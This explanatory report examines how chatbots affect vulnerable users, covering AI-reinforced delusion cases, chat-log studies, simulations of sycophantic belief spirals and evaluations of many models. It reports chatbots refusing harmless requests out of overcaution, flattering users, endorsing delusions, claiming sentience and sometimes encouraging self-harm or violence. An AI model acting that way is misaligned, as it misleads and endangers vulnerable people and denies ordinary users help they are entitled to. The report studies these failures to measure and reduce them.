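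A compromise is to keep maximising average reward but limit a particular harm. Shapira and colleagues do this for sycophancy. They find the model closest to what normal training would have produced, among those no more sycophantic than the model was before this training. In practice this means subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) changes the training target to a mix of long-term outcomes related to users' welfare, so that keeping people talking is not enough on its own. The researchers would also have stopped their live experiment if distress or complaints had risen. That rule is sensible, but if it uses only the totals, it will have trouble detecting a difference such as 35 events against 49.

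Test conversations avoid the need for a huge trial. A trial needs more than three million people per arm to include 2,200 vulnerable ones, but evaluators can write 2,200 conversations in the voice of someone who is becoming manic and run them on both versions of the assistant before anyone is at risk. The results depend on how realistic the conversations are, and an assistant that responds badly only to a clue the evaluators left out will still pass.

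### What protection costs everyone else

The obvious objection to designing an assistant around its most fragile users is that it will be worse for everybody. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot with this kind of problem. Around the fifth and sixth versions, it refused more than 30% of harmless requests in internal tests. The developers attributed this to over-cautious safety tuning and corrected it. By the last version, the rate among real users had fallen from over 20% to under 5%. The developers could fix this quickly because needless refusals annoy ordinary users and show up in ordinary metrics. Excessive agreement pleases those users, so a company relying on the same metrics will correct it much more slowly.

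Some ways of protecting users also need not lower satisfaction. Eshuijs and colleagues analysed what their simulated users rewarded and found that refusals and words of caution lowered ratings in every setting. In the two advice settings, referrals to a professional lowered ratings too, while questions to the user raised them. Asking the student when he last slept may therefore not reduce satisfaction, but reciting a disclaimer probably will.

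*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that when users talked about distress over outside events, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 percentage points less often if the user was at high psychological risk. Replika, a companion app, asked high-risk users more questions when they described inner distress. The paper presents these comparisons as exploratory because some of the groups were small.

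Other protections do make the assistant worse for typical users, and this can lower the average benefit. In the example from the beginning of this section, going back to the less warm assistant takes 0.1 units from each typical user and gives 100 back to each vulnerable one, but lowers the average by 0.03. If those numbers are right, anyone who thinks only total benefit matters should keep the warmer assistant. Others will deny that hundreds of millions of slightly pleasanter chats can make up for thousands of ruined lives, whatever the total. Better measurement would not settle that disagreement, but it would show both sides how much each group gains or loses.

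The objection is most serious when the people who lose out are vulnerable themselves. Of the 700 vulnerable users who got the worse version in the imaginary trial, 651 came to no serious harm. Some of them may have been like the bereaved man and benefited from the warmth. If enough of them did, even the average for vulnerable users would rise while 14 more of them came to serious harm. A company that tracks this group separately therefore still has to count serious harms on their own. It also has to count what people lose when the assistant declines to engage. Kempermann and colleagues point out that language models are cheap, always available and fluent in many languages, which makes them a likely source of advice for people who cannot get it from a professional. If the assistant answers with a helpline number every time the bereaved man mentions his wife at two in the morning, he may have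 nobody else to talk to about her.

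## Reported cases of AI-reinforced delusion

The student and the bereaved man are invented, but since 2025 doctors, reporters and lawyers have described real people who lost touch with reality while talking to a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis and conflates several claims. The narrower term "AI-reinforced delusion" means a delusion that a chatbot's replies helped to start, strengthen or sustain.

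### Four claims in one phrase

A report of "AI psychosis" may mean any of these:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| New delusion | Without the chatbot, the person would not have become delusional | More new cases among heavy users than among similar people who use chatbots little, with the heavy use starting before any symptoms |
| Worse delusion | The replies made an existing or emerging delusion stronger, longer or earlier | A dated record of the belief before and during use, and a comparison with similar patients who did not use a chatbot |
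| Chatbot as theme | The delusion is about a chatbot | The patient's own account of the belief |
| Heavy use as a symptom | Someone who was already falling ill talked to a chatbot a great deal | Signs of illness from before the use increased, and an illness no worse than in similar patients |

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it. Sarma tells López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that long chatbot sessions could likewise be a symptom rather than a cause.

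People can also have delusions about a chatbot they have never used. As early as 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. In *Machine madness*, a case report from Dartmouth, Caldwell and Ho (2025) note that delusions often reflect the preoccupations of the wider society. Someone who now believes that ChatGPT is watching them might once have believed the same of the radio.

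A delusion counts as AI-reinforced only if it is new or has worsened. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and the replies may then make the illness worse. Showing that the illness came first therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot worsened it.

### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at UCSF, is one of the first detailed clinical accounts of AI-reinforced delusion. It describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who took medication, including a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania, and she knew from her studies and her job how language models work.

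She first used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. Along with everyday questions, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" him. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was not possible, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

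Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and with racing speech. She was sure that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. ChatGPT by then ran on GPT-5, which she had found "much harder to manipulate". She spent three days in hospital and recovered again.

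The logs are good evidence that the chatbot strengthened the woman's belief as it formed. Pierre and colleagues contrast this with delusions about television or radio, where the device is only a passive object. The logs are much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused her psychosis, because she had lost sleep, was taking a stimulant, described herself as prone to magical thinking, and had already expressed most of the delusion in her question about her brother. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that her relapse, which occurred largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, suggests the chatbot's role may have been more coincidental than causal.

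The chatbot may also have harmed her simply by keeping her up for a second night, as a video game could have. Making the model less flattering would not necessarily have prevented that, but having it suggest that she go to bed might have.

Drugs complicate some of the other clinical cases. Caldwell and Ho's patient had a drug-induced psychosis at the same time as the apparent AI-related one. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not the primary cause. Even if a chatbot adds nothing to a delusion, it can make the illness worse by giving the patient reasons to distrust the people treating them.

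### Cases from newspapers and courts

The best-known cases come from the press. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, became convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, came to believe he was living in a simulation. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who are mostly psychiatrists, retell the story of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two who began by asking ChatGPT about her marriage and came to believe in interdimensional "guardians".

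Reporters can read the conversations and interview the family, but they cannot take a psychiatric history. Pierre and colleagues suspect that some people whom the press described as previously healthy had risk factors that nobody had looked for, including undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, lost sleep, cannabis use, and high caffeine intake. The list is long enough that a sceptic could find something on it for almost anyone, so a risk factor discovered afterwards doesn't show that the person would have fallen ill anyway.

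Lawsuits make more documents public, but each side selects from them. At the start of July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder (an illness that brings episodes of mania and, usually, of depression) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into delusions he already had and shared with it, and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI responds that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the complaint as reportedly the first to focus on the company's impact on disabled people.

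Two October 2026 lawsuits make the stronger claim that ChatGPT caused psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation representing the plaintiffs alongside a law firm, alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left Mariah Hill and Garrett Works with "AI-induced psychosis". Hill, like Ms. A, wanted to communicate with someone who had died. The organisation's announcement includes no response from OpenAI. Tech Justice Law expects the suits to join other product liability cases about ChatGPT that a San Francisco court is handling together.

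As plaintiffs, Hill and Works have a harder task than the man with bipolar disorder, who can point to a delusion and to replies that allegedly reinforced it. To show that the chatbot caused an illness, they would need some idea of what would have happened to them without it, and they cannot get that from their own chat logs.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Most accounts quote a few striking messages from conversations thousands of messages long. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed all 391,562 messages, from 4,761 conversations, that 19 people gave them. The participants or their relatives had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. Brooks was among those who put the researchers in touch with participants.

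Five of the researchers read samples from all the logs and drew up a list of 53 codes, each describing something that users or chatbots did. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, they cut the list to 28. One code, for example, applies when a chatbot claims or implies that it is conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each relevant code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match, but codes related to harm and a few others required at least 9.

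| What the messages contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of user messages |
| At least one marker of sycophancy | Over 80% of chatbot messages |
| A claim that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |

About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Most such sessions would be harmless for the novelist with the bugged kettle, but a delusion can evidently start with a request like hers.

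To check Gemini's work, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.61 among the humans and 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority, which is respectable for such subjective questions. For one code, whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, Gemini's agreement with the humans was only 0.08.

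Gemini found the feature it was checking for in 49 of the 280 random messages, while the human majority found it in 25. Gemini may therefore have overcounted by a factor of about two on average, so the percentages in the table may be too high. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small and some codes were much more reliable than others.

Three participants also contributed 57% of the messages, and one of them contributed 31% (121,415 messages). This may explain why Moore and colleagues say in their introduction that over 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but show over 70% in a chart that weights every participant equally.

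Even the 70% figure is hard to interpret. One of the most common markers of sycophancy is restating what the user has just said. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, but good therapists do it too. Nobody has applied the same codes to the logs of ordinary users, so 70% could be typical of GPT-4o, the model behind about four-fifths of the chats. The chatbots' claims of grand significance are harder to excuse, such as when one told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions of dollars.

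Two researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones, then looked at how Gemini had classified the chatbot's replies over the next three messages:

| Within three messages, the chatbot | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
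| Discouraged harm | 56.4% (including referrals to outside help) | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3%, or 17% in another passage |

The paper doesn't explain the two figures for encouraging violence, but even the lower one would mean that chatbots encouraged violence after about 14 of the 82 messages. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company, believing they had killed the user's AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, then taking revenge with her if the user still wanted to. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

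When either the user or the chatbot sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues say romantic talk could promote heavy use or result from it. A user who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely to keep talking to it whatever it writes next.

Every participant in the study came forward because of harm, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes. So the study can't show how common these conversations are, or whether the same people would have stayed well with a blunter chatbot. It does show that chatbots in real conversations with people expressing delusions endorsed and embellished what users told them, sometimes for months. This makes it plausible that chatbots worsen delusions, but it is little evidence about whether they cause them.

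### What psychiatric records show

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. He led the first large search for such cases in medical records, which don't depend on patients coming forward to report a grievance. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how his team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The records held over ten million notes, according to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), and Futurism reports that 181 of these notes mentioned chatbots.

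Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, along with suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and mania may also have worsened in some patients. Other patients seemed to benefit, for instance by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the team searched. OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot, so the Danish figure is not a rate of harm among chatbot users. A case was counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, which is why Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. Notes about apparent harm became more common over time, but he thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of it.

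A larger American study separates some of the four claims. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but showed no evidence of having used a chatbot. The second group is a clear example of the chatbot as a theme, and a keyword count of "AI psychosis" would have included them and been twice as high.

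The researchers classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases that involved chatbot use. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients (64%) and was the object of the delusion in six (21%). That leaves at most four patients whose symptoms it might have set off. Vanderbilt's records therefore contain far more evidence of worsened delusions than of new ones, although the researchers used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

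Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of the 28 who had delusions about AI but hadn't used it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such a gap about three times in a hundred. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people whose psychosis is just beginning find it confusing and are "hungry for answers", which they can get from a chatbot at any hour. Age could also explain the gap. First episodes tend to happen to young people, and if young people also use chatbots more, first episodes would be more common among patients who had used AI.

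Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) presented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, although those months make up only about 57% of the study period. The researchers point to that model's well-documented sycophancy. However, chatbots also gained many users over the same months, and clinicians heard much more about AI psychosis. Either change would have raised the count.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

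Some people would have a first psychotic episode each year whether or not they used a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in every 100,000 adults do, and that chatbots have no effect on the number. Among 800 million users, there would still be 240,000 first episodes a year. If 1% of these people had been talking to a chatbot for hours a day beforehand, there would be 2,400 cases a year in which a healthy person used a chatbot intensively and then had a breakdown. That is enough for a newspaper to report six a day, even though chatbots caused none of them.

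Chat logs can provide a partial answer to this objection because they show how the chatbot replied. Even if the chatbot use and the onset of psychosis coincided by chance, replies telling a deluded user that they were on the edge of something could have made the illness worse.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. If Sheffield is right that people turn to chatbots to make sense of early symptoms, chatbot use will rise in the weeks before a diagnosis even if every reply is sensible. Researchers who date the illness from the first hospital visit will then find that heavy use came first and may mistake a symptom for a cause.

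Reporting bias can lead to both over-reporting and under-reporting. Press coverage encourages patients, relatives and doctors to connect a breakdown with a chatbot that they might not have mentioned in 2023. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which can leave their doctors without important evidence. The review concludes that the research so far shows only that symptoms and chatbot use occur around the same time, not that one causes or worsens the other.

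After reading about AI psychosis in the news, the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston hospital, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). He says clinicians in emergency departments and outpatient clinics are seeing something very different from what the press describes.

His observation is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter a great deal. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes by 5%, the same 800 million users would have 12,000 extra episodes a year. A clinic that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see about 105, and nobody working there would notice, because its count already varies by about ten from year to year by chance.

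### What a sound study would compare

To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to recruit people with no symptoms, record their chatbot use and follow them for a long time. They could then compare heavy users with light users of the same age who have similar sleep, drug use and family history. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, the study would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate within a year, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 20% increase would require about 1.4 million in each group.

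A cheaper design is to recruit people who have just had a first episode of psychosis, find similar people who haven't, and compare how both groups used chatbots beforehand. Researchers would need chat logs, because someone who has read about AI psychosis may remember their own chatbot use differently. They would also have to establish when the first symptoms appeared and count only the use before that date, which is difficult when an illness begins with a few nights of poor sleep and an odd idea.

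Companies are best placed to rule out reverse causation because they can randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant. If users given a version that agrees with them more fall ill more often, their illness can't explain which version they got. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 didn't allow this comparison because it went to everyone and lasted only a few days. A company would also need a lawful way to learn who became ill, and it could not ethically give people a version it expected to harm them. But it could compare its current assistant with one it hopes is safer.

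Whether chatbots worsen delusions should be easier to study than whether they cause them, because researchers can begin with people who are already ill and need far fewer participants. They could track symptoms and conversations week by week, or randomly assign some patients to a plan that limits chatbot use alongside their normal treatment. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, López González reports. This could show whether a belief changed before or after a chatbot endorsed it. Sarma also hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard wants clinicians to begin by publishing detailed case reports with their patients' consent. More case reports would help researchers decide what to measure, but they would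 still lack a comparison group.

### Whether to warn people now

Østergaard doesn't think doctors should wait for such studies. He accepts that his work does not prove causation, but argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He wants clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use, and governments to stop letting companies decide whether their own products are safe enough. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reports that psychologists in the United States are also pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users.

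Østergaard and Torous disagree less than they seem to. Torous doubts that there is a wave of new patients. Østergaard's advice rests mainly on harm to people who are already ill, for which the evidence is better, and a warning requires less proof than a court verdict. Asking a patient with schizophrenia what they talk to ChatGPT about takes a psychiatrist a minute and may reveal that the patient has been discussing whether to stop their medication. The clinicians who reported the drug-induced case also suggest that, where clinically indicated, they and the patient could consider a plan to restrict chatbot access during an acute episode. That would interfere much less with the patient's life than a permanent ban.

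A blanket warning has more drawbacks. Some of the Danish patients seemed to be using chatbots to feel less alone, and the woman with the spreadsheet would gain nothing from being afraid of one. The warning would also miss many of the people it is meant for. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so beforehand they would have had little reason to think that advice for people with schizophrenia applied to them.

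## How a chatbot feeds a delusion, and how models score when tested

A chatbot feeds a delusion through repeated agreement; agreeing once with an odd idea probably does little harm. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it and adds detail, and the user returns more certain and with more questions. By then the chatbot's earlier replies are part of the conversation, and it tends to stay consistent with them.

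Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) recorded a small example in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had one language model play a user suspicious of vaccines in a conversation with GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote, "You're not imagining a conspiracy", and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. After drafting it, GPT-4o wrote that the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and offered to add a fake denial from management.

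### A perfect reasoner talks to a flatterer

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only a careless or gullible person would fall for this. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and had her talk to a chatbot that is sycophantic some of the time.

Suppose she wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. In fact they are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. The evidence consists of news headlines, some alarming and some reassuring. If vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3 in 5 chance of being reassuring. If they are dangerous, each has a 3 in 5 chance of being alarming. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

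1. She voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her beliefs. At 50% she is as likely to voice doubt as confidence. This time she says she has doubts about the flu shot.
2. The chatbot looks at two headlines. Say one is alarming and the other reassuring.
3. The chatbot picks what to report. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Here the sycophantic reply is the alarming headline.
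4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

By Bayes' rule, her new belief that vaccines are dangerous is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

In the next round she has a 60% chance of voicing doubt again, and another alarming headline would take her to 69%. Each alarming headline multiplies her odds by 1.5, so once she has heard twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, her odds are about 130 to 1 and she is over 99% sure of something false. The chatbot flatters whatever she last said, and her own beliefs determine what she says next, so she can become this certain even though the chatbot has no goal of convincing her.

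The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50% to 70% across leading models as a rough guide to real systems. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points. With an impartial chatbot, the simulated user very rarely became 99% certain of the falsehood. This happened significantly more often even at a rate of 10%. At 100% it happened in half of all conversations, because no real evidence reached her and she became certain of whichever view she had happened to lean towards early on.

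The researchers also tried a chatbot that made up headlines at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled her too, but at every rate above zero it did so less often than the sycophantic chatbot. The difference isolates the effect of the feedback loop, because random inventions don't become more one-sided as she grows more certain.

### True facts and fair warnings

To test whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would help, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that can report only real headlines but chooses which. When the user voices doubt, it can give her an alarming headline whenever at least one of the two available is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would give her an alarming headline only 40% of the time.

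The simulation is simple enough to calculate the risk directly from its settings. The table gives the share of conversations in which she would ever become 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversations had no end. Most of the figures are somewhat lower if conversations stop at 100 rounds, as they do in the paper.

| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that reports only true facts |
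|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Honesty about individual facts helps a great deal, but a chatbot can still mislead a user by choosing which true facts to report. While she is undecided about whether vaccines are dangerous, this selection does no damage on average, because it favours her doubts about vaccines and her confidence in them equally. Once she is more than about 71% sure that they are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot will report alarming headlines more often than reassuring ones, and each round will, on average, take her further from the truth.

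The other remedy is to warn her that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she has to estimate that from its replies while also making up her mind about vaccines. She does much better with the warning, and her risk is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only when the sycophancy rate is between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, she soon notices the sycophancy and stops trusting the chatbot. If the chatbot is also restricted to true facts, she is still at some risk, and slightly more than if it could make things up, apparently because selective truth is harder to spot.

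A warned user who understands the chatbot's strategy is in little remaining danger, because her beliefs are well calibrated. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in a falsehood, she needs evidence that favours it by 99 to 1. Such misleading evidence can turn up in at most about one in a hundred conversations, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

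The unwarned user is at far greater risk, but she reasons perfectly from one badly wrong belief, that the chatbot picks its facts at random. The simulation shows that careful reasoning will not protect someone who has misjudged their source. This is less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests, but it is a good reason not to blame the people this happens to. Knowing about flattery also seems to help real people less than it helps the simulated user. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, and both carried on.

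The simulation leaves out most of what psychiatrists mean by psychosis. The simulated user never loses sleep or develops an elevated mood, and enough reassuring headlines would change her mind, whereas a delusion by definition resists contrary evidence. Her only source of information is the chatbot. A real user could also ask a sister or a doctor, unless time with the chatbot has already replaced time with other people. The paper acknowledges that it covers only beliefs, and that people in these cases often withdraw from others and spend far too long with the chatbot. The simulation explains how someone could be talked into an error, which may be how some delusions begin.

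### The chatbot's consistency with itself

The simulated chatbot also starts afresh each round, and if the user changed her mind, it would flatter her new opinion just as readily. A real chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own messages. If it has already written forty replies explaining the user's cosmic mission, the most natural next reply is one that continues the explanation.

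*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this matters, using the chat logs from Moore, Anthis and colleagues' study of 19 people. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. By its count, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

They then fitted a statistical model that predicts each message from the ones before it. Every endorsement gives a push towards further endorsements, and the push fades with time. For a chatbot message, the prediction is

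log-odds of endorsing = baseline + push from the user's earlier messages + push from the chatbot's own earlier messages

The equation for a user's message has the same form, so there are four kinds of influence. Each has an initial strength and a half-life, the number of turns it takes to fade by half.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
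|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user says something delusional, the chatbot is much more likely to go along with it in its next reply, but only about a fifth of that effect remains a turn later. The chatbot's own earlier endorsements of delusions have a weaker initial effect, but about three-quarters of it carries over from each turn to the next, so the effects add up. This accumulated effect averages 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion. For a typical participant's chatbot, that would raise the chance from a baseline of 7% to about 19%, before counting anything the user had said. In a quarter of chatbot messages, the accumulated effect multiplied the odds by more than seven.

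By this estimate, the chatbot's agreement with its own earlier replies mattered more over a whole conversation than its agreement with the user, although sycophancy is usually suspected as the main cause in these cases. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

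The table also shows that a user's push on themselves is nearly as strong and as lasting as the chatbot's push on itself. The chatbot's total push is almost three times as large, mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. That difference in frequency could partly reflect how people type. If a user spends an evening discussing a theory of time but types little more than "go on", the chatbot's long answers will be marked as delusional and the user's messages often won't, even if the user believes every word.

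To test whether the chatbots affected the users at all, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the statistical model. The model then predicted the messages much less well (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, far beyond chance). This is evidence that what chatbots wrote helps predict what users wrote next, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots changed users' minds. Something else could drive both, such as a topic that lasts for an hour or a user's worsening mania. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the experiment that would settle the question would be unethical, because it would involve deliberately drawing people into long delusional conversations.

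### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can experiment on chatbots without endangering anyone, though, by giving different models the same conversation and comparing their replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using logs from 18 of the same 19 people. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours they wanted to test.

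For each message the user had sent in such a stretch, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply matches the behaviour in question, using the same 0-to-10 scoring as the original study of the logs. The researchers then discard the reply, so when the tested model answers the user's next message, it sees the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. A model's result for each behaviour is the percentage of its replies that match. In an earlier check against human raters on these behaviours, GPT-5.1 was right about 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, so small differences between models mean little.

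Four of the behaviours make up a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking about metaphysical themes. On average, GPT-4o's replies showed these behaviours 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The rate of endorsing a delusion fell further, from 36.7% to 1.2%. Most of the behaviour that remains in GPT-5.4 is metaphysical talk, some of which may be harmless.

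The table shows four individual behaviours for a selection of models. A higher figure is better only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims to be sentient | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 69.1% |
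| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
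| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Moore and colleagues advise against ranking companies by these figures, because the models came out at different times. Comparisons within a family are fairer, and in those the newer or larger model didn't always do better. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on the first three measures, and GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 on the same three. When a user said they had promised to make the chatbot feel things, Mini replied that it didn't have feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 played along and called the promise perhaps the most important thing anyone had said to it. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest Claude model in the test, showed romantic interest about three times as often as Haiku, the smallest.

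A low rate of bad behaviour also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom endorsed delusions or flirted, but it discouraged self-harm in only about one in eighteen replies.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made little difference. For GPT-5.4, the change in the delusional category was too small to distinguish from zero. The written reasoning of a larger Qwen model suggests one explanation. A user announced plans to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", classified the exchange as creative role-play, and answered that it had been born for this mission. Role-play would justify that answer for the novelist with the bugged kettle, but this user seems to have meant it.

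### The effect of a long conversation

Twenty messages are a small part of conversations that can run to thousands. To test the effect of length, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations before the selected stretches. They tested only GPT-5.4 this way. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

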